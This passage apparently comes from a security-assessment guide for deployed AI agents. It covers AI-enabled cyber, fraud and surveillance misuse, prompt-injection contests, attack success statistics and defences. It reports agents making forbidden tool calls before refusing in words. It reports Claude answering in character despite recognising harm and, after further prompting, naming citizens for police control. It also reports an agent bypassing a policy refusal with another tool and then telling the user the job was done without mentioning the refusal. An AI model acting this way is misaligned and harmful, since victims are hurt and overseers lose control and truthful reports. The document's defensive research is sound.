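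The group automated both writing its malware and keeping it undetected. Its agents checked whether security products had begun to recognise its programs, and they altered and rebuilt any detected program until the product no longer detected it. Security companies normally slow spies down by publishing ways to detect their tools, which forces the spies to spend time replacing them. Anthropic argues that this automation shifts the extra work back to the defenders, at least in theory.

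*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 (67.3%) had used AI to develop malware, while only 54 had used it to move around inside a network after breaking in. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) therefore treats most of this use as preparation for attacks.

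The 67.3% applies only to accounts the researchers picked for having enough detail to classify, not to all banned accounts or all users. In practice, the malware category includes scripts for managing accounts automatically or disguising a browser. It also counts attempts to build tools, whether or not anyone used them against a victim.

The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The rating is Anthropic's own, and an account can score highly without any known victim. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise, but they also saw more people using Claude once inside a network.

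The espionage group of November 2025 received the maximum risk score of 100, yet it used 30 attack techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts did. It stood out because it had built software around Claude to link the steps and run them without a person. A company's own agent may already have tools, memory and permission to run code, so an attacker who takes control of it has less of this software to build.

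### Fraud and impersonation

Fraudsters want large amounts of believable text and a way to keep conversations going, and the dating-app studio used Claude for both. Over two weeks in April 2026, it used more than 4,700 invented profiles to send about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 real people. Users paid to continue the conversations. The studio also paid some real people to make video calls and follow users on social media, which helped convince doubters. Anthropic found roughly three invented profiles for each real one.

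The victims lost money, and some were vulnerable. A few told the invented partner about a serious illness or acute distress. In a small number of the sampled exchanges, the model identified the harm in its reasoning but still answered in character. The deception was hard to detect from a single conversation because the payments and the claim that everyone was human appeared elsewhere in the app.

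Impersonation can also target one person's friends. An operation linked to the People's Mojahedin, an exiled Iranian opposition group, had an agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and copy the activist's style. The agent then held live political conversations with the activist's contacts, who, as far as Anthropic knows, were unaware of the impersonation. The operators kept files on people inside Iran that included their arrest histories, so contacts who spoke freely to the agent were taking a risk they couldn't judge.

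### Propaganda

Governments, political parties and companies pay for propaganda that seems to come from ordinary citizens or independent journalists. A French advertising agency, LKM Company, used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, and changed its political position to suit the client. Most of the articles drew little visible response from real readers.

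A Russian operation in the Central African Republic produced less text but reached a real audience, because a radio station broadcast its material every day. Claude refused the operator's most dangerous request, to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. The operator turned to anonymous sources instead. In these two cases the harm depended more on distribution than on writing, so an assessor should worry most about agents that can publish through channels people already trust, such as a newspaper's website or a ministry's account.

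### Surveillance of individuals

State security services and their suppliers want profiles of particular people, who may be arrested or worse as a result. One consultant, probably based in Mali's capital, built the largest system in Anthropic's report, using Claude in place of an engineering team. The system monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks and can write an intelligence file on any phone number. The consultant had the warrant requirement removed from the component that writes these files. Anthropic banned the account, but this did not affect the finished system because it runs on local models.

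Much of this work resembles ordinary software development. Claude refused explicit requests from two Iranian units to profile people, but Anthropic admits that its safeguards let through many requests for the software that does the profiling. Claude also refused to write a report on suppressing unrest for a Chinese user linked to the police, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens for the police to control, for example by monitoring their movements or stopping them from filing petitions.

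### Sexual abuse imagery and deepfakes

People make sexual images of children, or of adults who have not consented, for their own use, to sell, to humiliate someone they know or to extort money. If the image shows a real person, each new copy harms them again, and they can't get the copies back. Anthropic's seven areas do not include such imagery, but Claude could not generate images at the time, so the omission doesn't mean the problem is rare.

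The closest cases in the report are political deepfakes, which are faked recordings or pictures of real people. A user working alongside one of the Iranian surveillance units used Claude to set up a production line that cloned the voices of three Iranian writers for propaganda. A Bangladeshi operator had Claude write descriptions for at least 1,500 fake news pictures and probably gave those descriptions to other companies' image models. An assessor should therefore check any image and voice tools that an agent can call, even if the agent's own model produces only text. Access to photographs also matters, because a school's agent that can open class pictures can obtain images of real children's faces.

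### Help with weapons

Armed groups, military suppliers and state research programmes have sought help that the rules forbid. A group in northern Yemen used Claude Code in place of human programmers to work on guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon.

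The five biological cases are harder to judge because they involve working scientists whose research could lead to medicines as well as weapons. Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. In one case, a customer of an unauthorised reseller used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application for poxvirus research in about an hour. The classifier allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus, though the same knowledge could help somebody strengthen one. Anthropic takes the cases as evidence that researchers tied to certain states keep trying to get around its controls, not that an attack is imminent.

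### Whether refusing in chat predicts refusing as an agent

An operator may choose a model because it reliably refuses harmful requests in conversation, but researchers have long doubted that this carries over to agents. In an early study by Kumar and colleagues, a browser agent running on GPT-4o attempted 98 of 100 harmful tasks that the same model had refused in chat. AgentHarm, a set of harmful multi-step tasks published by Andriushchenko and colleagues in 2025, also found models surprisingly compliant. Both studies tested models that developers have since replaced, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest.

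In newer tests, agents still sometimes refuse in words after making the forbidden tool call. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, gave six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, tools for work such as handling patient records, and all six did this. They counted 219 cases even when the models had explicit safety instructions. They scored the agent's last message, so some of these agents may have opened the records and then declined to share them. Refusing only after the call would be a fairly small failure if the call looked something up, but a serious one if it made a bank transfer.

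Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, measured the gap more directly. They gave five open models matched requests, first in plain chat and then with tools for finance, healthcare, education or law. They then counted how many of the harmful requests that a model had refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call. The last two columns of the table show the results when the operator's instructions were neutral and when they included safety reminders. The overall figure also includes results from a third set of instructions, which encouraged tool use.

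| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Refused in chat, but unsafe with tools | The same, with neutral instructions | The same, with safety reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% | 63% | 39% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 25% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 25% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 8% | 4% |

Qwen and Llama refused almost equally often in chat, but Qwen was more than twice as likely to go on to make an unsafe tool call. Command R called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe, so its low rate seems to reflect little tool use in general rather than safety. These models are older and mostly small. The versions of the requests with tools also named the tool to use, so some of the gap between the chat and tool results may come from the wording.

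The researchers also looked for a cause inside the models and found a pattern of internal activity that separates harmful from harmless requests and is closely tied to refusal. In four of the five models, this activity was weaker when tools were available, and weaker activity predicted unsafe calls in all five. Restoring it prevented only some of the unsafe calls, mostly by stopping the model from using a tool. The weaker activity is therefore part of the explanation and possibly a useful warning sign, but restoring it is a crude way to control the model.

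Sun and colleagues found something similar with phones. GUI-Owl identified more than two thirds of the misuse when asked whether instructions were harmful, but it carried out almost all of the same instructions when given them as tasks.

*Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) concluded that written refusals and safe tool calls are partly connected, and that the strength of the connection depends on the model. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compared scientific agents with their underlying models and found that the agent's software sometimes raised the refusal rate and sometimes lowered it. A good safety score in chat is therefore a reason to shortlist a model, but the operator still has to test the finished agent.

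How often agents refuse harmful tasks depends on the model and the test conditions. In *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026), refusal rates ranged from 35.2% to 94.3% across models. *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (2025) reports that GPT-5 refused about 91% of harmful tasks in an idealised setting and 78% in a realistic one. It also refused more harmless tasks in the idealised setting (18% against 8%), so part of the difference came from a greater tendency to refuse any task.

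Testers should also check what counts as a refusal. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) counts a response as a refusal only when the model declines because the request is harmful. An agent that says it has no tool for sending money has not refused to commit fraud, and it may comply once someone connects the tool.

### Whether attackers could get the same content elsewhere

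Sceptics object, with good evidence, that refusals achieve little if an attacker can get the same material from another model, particularly an open-weight one that anyone can download and run. Of the four open models whose refusals Sun and colleagues report, three never refused a misuse task and the fourth refused 2.2%. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports higher rates for newer models on a different set of 254 malicious agent tasks, of which K2-Horizon, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash fully refused between 47% and 62%. But people who run an open model themselves control its instructions and can alter the model, and no company can cut off their access.

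Attackers already switch between models. When Claude would refuse a request, a platform that served virologists sent it to a more permissive competitor. A Chinese military researcher who built targeting software with Claude also connected the software to a model on a private network. The objection that attackers can use another model is therefore largely right for a single piece of text, and one company's refusal may delay a determined person by only a few minutes.

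Anthropic replies that the harm AI adds depends on speed, scale and depth, none of which can be measured from a single text. The Russian group gained speed because its agents could rebuild malware as soon as a security product recognised it. The dating studio gained scale by running thousands of conversations at once. Depth means doing work that a person lacks the skill to do. One operator aligned with the Chinese government, who spoke no Arabic, used Claude to write to possible informants in Syria in the local dialect and to translate their answers as they arrived. A weaker model might write one convincing message but fail to sustain such an exchange for days.

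The criminals steal keys and open thousands of fake accounts to reach Claude when they could download a model for free, which is some evidence that they need a better model. But thieves may want stolen keys for other reasons, so the thefts don't prove this. Anthropic's estimates of added harm are also uncertain, because nobody can observe what the same people would have achieved without Claude. The volume of output can also be a misleading measure of harm, since LKM Company produced thousands of articles that hardly anyone read.

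For a company assessing its own agent, the objection that attackers could use an open-weight model instead is strongest when the agent would supply only text or code. If someone talks an online shop's support agent into writing malware, the shop pays for the computing and may be embarrassed, but the attacker could have used a downloaded model. If the agent sends a fraudulent refund notice to the shop's customers, it supplies their addresses, their recent orders and the shop's genuine email account, none of which come with an open-weight model.

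## Estimating how likely a failure is and how much harm it would do

To decide which failures to deal with first, an assessor has to estimate how likely each one is and how much harm it would do. Published tests help with likelihood, but their results range from 0% to more than 90%, sometimes for the same model, so a rate means little without knowing the test method.

### How testers measure an attack success rate

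Testers give an agent some tools, a rule and an ordinary task, then let an attacker try to make it break the rule. The attack success rate depends on who attacks, which tools the agent has, how many tries the attacker gets and what the testers count as a success.

As CAISI's tests showed, a low success rate may only mean that the attacks were weak. A fixed set of known attacks takes little effort to run and makes models easy to compare, while an adaptive attacker studies how the agent responds and changes its approach. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a developer's report on its tests of a new model, gives a more recent example. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models, ran an automated attacker called Shade in 40 coding scenarios. Shade succeeded in 2.68% of its attempts against Claude Opus 5. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version of Shade for longer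 and on more varied attacks, and this version succeeded in 90.93% of its attempts against the same model in the same scenarios.

Both versions had trained on those 40 scenarios, an advantage real attackers rarely have, so neither figure predicts what would happen to a particular company. But the jump shows that a low rate may only mean the attacker was weak.

The agent's tools also affect the success rate, but the effect varies. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment in early 2026. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time. Fable 5.1 was also most vulnerable in graphical work when tested against a fixed set of attacks, but against Shade it failed far more often in coding (9.26% of attempts) than in graphical work (0.07%). So an assessor can't assume that one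 kind of tool is safer than another without testing both.

### Why an agent that fails its task can look safe

An agent can only fall for an attack that it encounters. Suppose testers hide an instruction in a document and run an agent 100 times. The agent often fails to find the document, so it opens it in only 40 runs, and it obeys the instruction in 10 of those. The testers report that the attack succeeded 10% of the time. A more capable agent that always found the document, and was just as easy to fool, would obey in 25 runs. It would look less safe only because it opened the document more often.

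Good tests don't count an agent as safe merely because it never met the attack or failed at its task. Anthropic chose environments for its browser tests in which the model always meets the attack. In GreyZone, Zhou and colleagues counted only completed runs with valid results, because a timeout doesn't show that an agent resisted anything. The Singapore and Korean institutes reported how many runs were both safe and correct.

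A strict control can also produce a misleadingly good score. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) ran a coding agent on one open model under several combinations of controls. The tightest isolation prevented all the harm they measured, but it also blocked legitimate uploads, so the agent succeeded in only 6 of 8 harmless runs in one set and 12 of 24 in another. Staff would probably loosen a control that stopped half their work, and it would then no longer prevent all of that harm.

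The same study measured which files changed and what data reached its destination. Counting blocked actions would have been easier but less reliable, since a control can log a block while the data leaves by another route. The study is too small to show how well these controls work in general, but its measurement method is worth copying.

### Two public competitions

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the largest public test of agents, held in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents running on 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces. They made about 1.8 million attempts and caused more than 62,000 rule violations. AI systems judged the attempts first, and experts from British and American government institutes heard appeals. Every model repeatedly committed every kind of violation the contest targeted.

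| What the attacker achieved | Attacks in the conversation | Attacks planted in content | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leak of confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% | 17.1% |
| A forbidden action | 4.2% | 36.8% | 15.9% |
| Forbidden content | 4.8% | 15.9% | 8.9% |
| A harmful aim that overrode the agent's safety rules | 7.0% | No figure | 7.0% |
| All violations | 5.7% | 27.1% | 12.7% |

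Planted attacks worked nearly five times as often as attacks in the conversation. Some of this gap may come from differences between scenarios, since players didn't necessarily use both methods equally on the same tasks. Even so, the gap is a good reason for the online shop to worry about gift messages as well as its chat window.

The organisers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and replayed them against 19 models, including some that had not been in the contest. One attempt per rule broke 20% to 60% of the rules, depending on the model, and ten attempts broke nearly all of them for most models. These attacks had all worked before, so the rates apply to an attacker with a proven collection, not a beginner. Attacks that had worked on the most resistant models also tended to work on the others. Larger and more capable models were not consistently more resistant.

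*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second contest, which used only planted attacks. In it, 464 people attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Success was harder in this contest because, in 32 of the scenarios, the agent had to take the harmful action and write a final answer that concealed it. In one, an assistant checking for urgent email had to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. Someone who reads only the summary would miss the deadline without knowing anything had gone wrong.

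Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound because players could see the conversation in advance and knew which action to trigger. The bound holds for attacks that must stay hidden and work in a single turn. An attacker who doesn't mind discovery, or who can adapt over several turns, might succeed more often than these rates suggest.

The success rates in these contests also depend heavily on the denominator. Players in the second contest made 271,588 attempts but submitted only 67,634 of them for judging, after seeing how the agent had responded. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of the attempts or 12.8% of the submissions. Similarly, the 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts in 2025 give a rate of about 3.4%, while the published average of 12.7% is per session.

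Some contests measure how many people succeed rather than how many attempts do. In *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*, Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025) studied 217 active players in a ten-day contest. About 98% solved the first task and 34% solved the last. A headline could report either figure as the rate at which people "break" AI, but neither measures how often a single attempt works.

### GreyZone's realistic applications

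GreyZone, published by Zhou and colleagues in November 2026, measured how well automated red-teaming services, which attack a system with its owner's permission, find weaknesses in agents. Four services each attempted 46 scenarios three times across 10 open-source applications, for 552 runs in total. Software checked whether the harm had happened. Each service succeeded in 21.0% to 25.4% of its runs, and together they broke 18 of the 46 scenarios at least once.

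Zhou and colleagues warn that a failed attack doesn't show that the agent is secure, so the other 28 scenarios may still be vulnerable. Each service could send up to ten messages in a direct attack but had only one try at planting an instruction. The quality of its attacks also depended on the model that wrote them, and Zhou and colleagues chose GPT models because some newer models may refuse to write attacks. However, the agents under attack ran on GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so an agent with a current model might resist more of these attacks.

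The results for individual applications are more useful than the averages.

| Application | What the attacker wanted | Successful runs out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Online shop | A purchase that broke the customer's instructions | 12 |
| Online shop | Customer data, store data, prices outside the limits or an unauthorised refund (four scenarios) | 0 in each |
| Email assistant | Phishing emails sent from the user's account | 12 |
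| Email assistant | Secrets from earlier emails | 11 |
| Email assistant | Private values from its knowledge base | 1 |
| Coding agent | Credentials | 6 |
| Coding agent | False entries in its memory, or an unauthorised network connection (two scenarios) | 0 in each |

The same application can therefore have no defense against one attack and be unaffected by another. A single success rate that a vendor advertises for its shopping agent averages over these differences, so the assessor needs the rate for the specific control being assessed.

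Counting each run as a success or a failure also hides how much the attacker got. Three of the services tied with 35 successes each, but only 29, 27 and 25 of those runs achieved everything the scenario asked for. In the coding agent's six failures, the attacker still obtained one of the four credentials that the software looked for, which may be enough to do serious damage.

### What developers report about current models

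Anthropic gives results for Fable 5.1 with and without its extra safeguards against prompt injection. The main safeguard is a probe, software that inspects what a tool returns and flags text that looks like a planted instruction before the model acts on it. In the browser tests, the safeguards also included a classifier that blocks dangerous actions.

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Successful attempts without safeguards | Successful attempts with safeguards | Scenarios broken at least once with safeguards |
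|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, first version of Shade | 9.26% | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger version of Shade | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Graphical interface, Shade | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Browser, attacks developed on an older model | 2.64% | 0% | 0 of 110 |

The last column matters most to a company that expects persistent attackers. With 200 attempts at each scenario, the stronger attacker succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40, despite a success rate of 12.80%.

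Another Anthropic safeguard made some of these results worse. When a classifier flags a request as a possible attempt to get help with hacking, it passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The stronger attacker succeeded only when the older model answered. Fable 5.1 resisted in all 2,826 requests it answered itself, so testing it alone would have missed the weakness.

The card also compares developers' models on a fixed set of 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. An attacker's chance of succeeding within 15 attempts was 1.0% against Fable 5.1 and 9.2% against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the lowest rate among other companies' models. For most of the rest, it was between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan ran the tests, but Anthropic published the comparison, and the companies' models may not have had equivalent safeguards switched on.

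*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol failed against about 0.01% of direct injections and 2.87% of indirect ones, which come through outside content. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in an earlier model. These figures don't show how OpenAI's models rank against Anthropic's, because the companies used different tests.

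A model that resists planted instructions may still comply with a malicious user. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test reported. But in tests without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. A company whose agent reads strangers' email needs the prompt injection results, while a company worried about dishonest users needs the refusal results.

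All these figures go out of date quickly. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) was already discussing the next Anthropic release on 11 November, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed six days later. The assessor should check exactly which version the agent runs on and repeat the organisation's own tests whenever that version changes.

### From one attempt to many

A rate per attempt understates the danger from someone who keeps trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the others, the chance that all *k* of them fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

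1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* at 1%, an attacker has a 1% chance after one attempt, about 10% after ten and about 63% after a hundred.

Even a test in which every attack failed leaves some doubt. A rule of thumb in statistics is that if none of *n* independent attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 divided by *n*. The attackers made ten attempts in each of the 110 browser scenarios, or 1,100 in all, so the true rate could be as high as about 0.27%. At that rate, 200 further attempts would have a 42% chance of at least one success.

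Real attempts are not independent, partly because an attacker quickly finds a weakness in some scenarios and can find none in others. The first version of Shade succeeded in 9.26% of its attempts against Fable 5.1. If every scenario had been equally weak, 200 attempts at each would almost certainly have broken all 40. Shade failed to break nine of them, so the formula overstated the danger to those.

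An attacker who finds a story that works can reuse it, so the next attempt is far more likely to succeed than the first. The same story may also work on other agents. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that falls for it. If those agents use the same model, the attempts may nearly all succeed or nearly all fail.

Detection can lower an attacker's chance of success. If the shop blocks an account after five suspicious messages, the attacker has to open a new account to continue, and may give up. The assessor should therefore use the formula for a rough estimate, then consider what would make this attacker's later attempts more or less likely to succeed.

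### The online shop's numbers

As an invented example, suppose that the online shop holds 20,000 customer records, that its support agent can open any of them, and that each attempt to talk the agent into misusing this access has a 0.5% chance of success. An attacker makes 200 attempts, each in a separate session. That number is plausible because GreyZone's services took between 68 and 133 seconds per run on average, so a program could make 200 attempts in about four to seven and a half hours.

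The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%. If one success exposes all 20,000 records, the expected exposure is about 12,700 records.

Now suppose the shop changes the order database so that each session can open only one record. The agent is no harder to persuade, so an attacker who makes 200 attempts, each with a 0.5% chance of success, still has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. But each success now exposes only one record, so the 200 attempts expose one record on average.

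| Version of the shop's agent | Chance of at least one success | Expected number of records exposed |
|---|---|---|
| As built | 63% | About 12,700 |
| With a model that is half as easy to persuade | 39% | About 7,900 |
| With a model that is a tenth as easy to persuade | 10% | About 1,900 |
| As built, but with one record per session | 63% | About 1 |

The shop would probably struggle to find a model ten times harder to persuade, and even such a model would leave an expected exposure of 1,900 records. The shop's own engineers could write the limit on records.

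The expected figure of 12,700 records is an average of two outcomes. In the original design, the attacker gets everything in 63% of cases and nothing in the other 37%. The shop's managers should see both the average and the chance of losing everything, since a small company might survive a modest leak every year but not the loss of its whole customer list.

If an attacker learns from a success, the attempts are no longer independent, and the attacker would expose more than one record. With the limit in place, 200 sessions can expose at most 200 records, even if every attempt works. The shop can rely on that maximum even though nobody knows the true success rate.

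### Judging severity

A simple scale is enough to rate the harm. The assessor should consider how many records are exposed, how sensitive the data is, whether anyone can undo the damage, and whether the attacker can take actions as well as read data.

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | A few | Hundreds | Thousands or more |
| Sensitivity | Facts that would embarrass nobody | Contact details, purchases, salaries | Health records, private messages, credentials, the address of someone in danger |
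| Reversibility | The owner can repair it within hours | Repair takes weeks or costs a lot | Nobody can undo it |
| What the attacker can do | Read one item | Read many items, or keep coming back | Change, send, pay or delete |

Averaging the four scores would hide the worst cases. One home address leaked from the women's refuge would score low for the number of people affected and for what the attacker can do, but high for sensitivity and difficulty of reversal. It is safer to set severity by the highest score and use the number of people affected to rank failures of equal severity.

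Estimating the loss in money can help managers compare this risk with others, but the estimate should be based on the organisation's own records and contracts. Cross cites an IBM estimate that a breach caused by prompt injection costs $5.89 million on average, though a shop with 20,000 customers and a bank with 20 million can't both use that figure for their own losses.

### How the ranking changes from one agent to another

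The ranking below of leaks, restricted access and forbidden content is a judgement that combines the severity scale with the test results. An assessor with different data or permissions might reasonably change the order.

| Agent | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop's support agent, as built | Leak of the customer list | Control of customers' accounts | Fraudulent or embarrassing messages |
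| An inbox assistant that can send email | Leak of private messages | Phishing emails to the user's contacts | Access to the user's other accounts |
| A coding agent that holds keys to live systems | Access to those systems | Malicious code in the company's product | Leak of source code |

The shop's ranking of these risks depends on how much one successful attack exposes. If code limits each session to one record, leaks fall to second place, even though the model is unchanged. Account takeover becomes the bigger worry because it gives an intruder lasting access.

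For an inbox assistant, leaked messages come first because they are sensitive and can't be made secret again, even though a leak usually exposes only one user and the people who write to that user. Phishing comes second because it arrives from an address that the recipients trust, and because GreyZone's attackers succeeded at it in every run. Access to other accounts could do more damage than either, and comes third only because the attacker has to do more, such as requesting a password reset from a bank and retrieving the code from the mailbox before it expires. If the mailbox belongs to the person who administers a company's accounts, access should probably move to first place.

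If a coding agent leaks a key, the main harm is that an attacker can delete data or change programs in the systems it opens. Malicious code is more serious here than in a support chat, because the company might ship it to every customer. Leaked source code is the least serious of these risks for most companies, since rivals may have little use for it, but it matters more to a company whose main asset is a secret algorithm.

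### Why tests break agents so often and large incidents are few

Serious documented incidents are rarer than one might expect if agents fail as often as these tests suggest. The largest well-documented case is the Instagram breach, which affected up to 20,225 people and which Meta attributes to a missing check. Microsoft said EchoLeak had affected no customers. The gap has several explanations, with different implications for an assessor.

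The tests make attacks easier than they are in practice. Players in the 2026 competition knew the agent's conversation and the exact action they had to trigger. Anthropic notes that real attackers usually don't know how their target has set up its agent, and that each further attempt increases the risk of detection. This explanation has the best support because it follows from the design of the tests. It is weaker for open-source agents, whose instructions anyone can read, and for support agents that customers can message as often as they like.

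Many attacks that succeed in tests would also do little damage. Anthropic checked the successful browser attacks by hand and found that all were in low-severity scenarios. Marking an email as read counts as a success in a competition, but it would do serious harm only if it made the user miss a deadline and lose a lot of money.

Criminals may have easier methods than manipulating agents, which would explain why Google's scan of the web found few advanced attacks. The ShinyHunters affiliates, for example, broke into many companies with stolen credentials, so they had no need to persuade an agent. But attackers are likely to turn to agents as companies protect their credentials better and give agents wider permissions.

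Some incidents may have gone unnoticed. Dziemian and colleagues collected more than 8,000 successful attacks, most of which left no sign in the agent's final answer. The agent's full record of actions might reveal such an attack, but they say these records are too long and complex for people to check effectively. Companies may also keep incidents quiet. Nobody knows how many cases are hidden, so an estimate can't rely much on this explanation.

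Most of these explanations concern how many serious attempts agents face or how many successes come to light. They have much less bearing on how likely an agent is to give way to a serious attempt. A quiet year is therefore a reason for the shop to assume fewer attempts in the formula, but not to lower the 0.5%. The number of attempts could rise within days if somebody published a method that worked, as happened when instructions for the Instagram takeovers spread on Telegram.

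## Limiting the harm and responding to a failure

An organisation can't control how many people attack its agent and has only modest influence over how easily they can manipulate the model, but it has far more control over what a successful attacker gets. That is why the online shop gained more from limiting each session to one record than it would have from a model ten times harder to manipulate. An assessor should therefore examine the agent's permissions first and the model last, unless the main worry is forbidden content.

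| Defence, in the order to consider it | Leaks | Restricted access | Forbidden content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce the agent's reach | Caps how much can leak | Caps what an intruder can open or change | Removes ways to send or publish it |
| Move checks into code | Blocks wrong recipients and wrong records | Blocks changes that lack proof of identity | Little effect, because code can't judge purpose |
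| Separate private data, strangers' text and outgoing channels | Strong against planted instructions | Some effect | Little effect |
| Require human approval | Stops some outgoing messages, but not answers in a chat | Strong for rare, serious changes | Some effect on text before publication |
| Train and filter the model | Lowers the odds | Lowers the odds | The main defence, together with account monitoring |

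### Reducing the agent's reach

The assessor can check which current task needs each permission in the inventory's reach column. Any permission that no task needs can be removed the same day. For the rest, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend replacing permanent keys with credentials that expire when a job ends, and granting extra rights only for the step that needs them. The shop's agent might normally read only the order under discussion, and gain the right to change an email address only after the customer enters the code.

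This protects against data leaks and unauthorized access no matter what an attacker tells the agent. It does less to prevent forbidden content. An agent without an email account can still write a scam message, although somebody else then has to send it.

Least privilege prevents an agent from doing jobs nobody planned for. A support agent confined to one order can't list every customer whose parcel was on a late lorry, so a member of staff has to do it, and sooner or later somebody proposes widening the agent's permissions. In an example from the agencies, an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts to reduce friction, and reviews those permissions only at launch. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and can change contracts and approve payments. Least privilege tends to fail like this, through a series of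 exceptions that each seemed reasonable, so somebody should review the permissions on fixed dates.

Some agents should not be deployed at all. David C suggests that a job may be a poor one for a language model if the organisation can't tolerate the risk that remains after the other defences. This test is more usable than the agencies' advice, which is to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. Taken literally, that advice would rule out the shop's support agent and nearly every office assistant.

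### Moving checks into code

A check in code should run at each tool call and rely on facts the agent can't edit. Liu (2026), in *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, built and compared two permission systems of this kind. Each checks who is asking, which file or account the call would actually touch, and whether a current permission covers it. In Liu's tests, both systems blocked all 18 scripted attacks and completed all 25 legitimate tasks.

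Liu wrote both the attacks and the checks, so the perfect score mainly confirms that the checks work as designed. A test with a live model is better evidence. On 24 simulated office tasks from a public test set, a DeepSeek model achieved four of the attacker's goals when nothing checked its calls. Both permission systems blocked every call the attacker wanted.

The checks added only about 0.3 milliseconds to copying a file. Their rigidity is a bigger problem. Liu set the permissions from a reference solution to each task, so they could block an agent that took a different but legitimate approach. Loosening the rules to allow the refused calls would have let four real attacks through.

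Checks in code limit leaks and unauthorized access, but each check covers only part of what an agent does. Permission to email a colleague covers the address but not the contents, so an agent can still send that colleague a password. One of several routes to the same action may also lack a check, which was Meta's explanation for the Instagram takeovers. And a check may block one action but not another that gets the same result.

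### Why a refusal should cover the result

Suppose the shop's payment system refuses a £300 refund because the order is too old, and the agent then gives the customer £300 in store credit. Each system applied its own rule correctly, but the shop has still lost the money.

In *From Denial to Detour*, Lian, Tsai and colleagues (2026) studied this behaviour in agents that were not under attack. They gave nine low-cost models 43 scenarios in which a tool call failed and another tool could achieve the same thing. Sometimes the call failed because of a technical fault, so switching tools was sensible. Other times the host, the software that runs the agent, had refused the call on policy grounds and told the agent so.

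The models could largely tell a refusal from a real fault until the researchers added one sentence of ordinary troubleshooting advice to the refusal. For seven of the nine models, the advice raised the share of runs that reached the forbidden result from 3–30% to 46–100%. The other two mostly ignored the advice, but they also coped less well with real faults.

In a test on real software, a user asked an agent running GPT-4o mini to put a customer list into a folder that an outside vendor collects every night. Company policy forbade this, and the host refused to move the file. When the refusal included no advice, the agent gave up in all ten runs. When the refusal included advice, the agent got the list into the folder in nine of ten runs. Each time, it used a copying tool that neither the advice nor the company's rule had mentioned, then told the user the job was done without mentioning the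 refusal.

Such advice is common because it helps agents recover from faults. In November 2026 the researchers collected 403 different refusal messages from public policy files for Google's Gemini CLI, and at least 62 of them included another way for the agent to continue. Most of this advice was harmless, but a dishonest tool supplier could write the same kind of advice on purpose, and a filter for malicious instructions would have little to detect.

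Lian and colleagues then tried several defences on four of the models. They counted how often the agents got around refusals of high-risk actions, such as disabling a second login check or exporting every customer record. They also counted how often the agents recovered from real faults, since a defence that stops all switching would make the agents much less useful.

| Defence | High-risk refusals bypassed | Recovery from real faults |
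|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 83% |
| A written rule against detours | 39% | 71% |
| A more explicit refusal that separates advice from policy | 44% | 77% |
| A second AI model that reviews each call | 7% | 9% |
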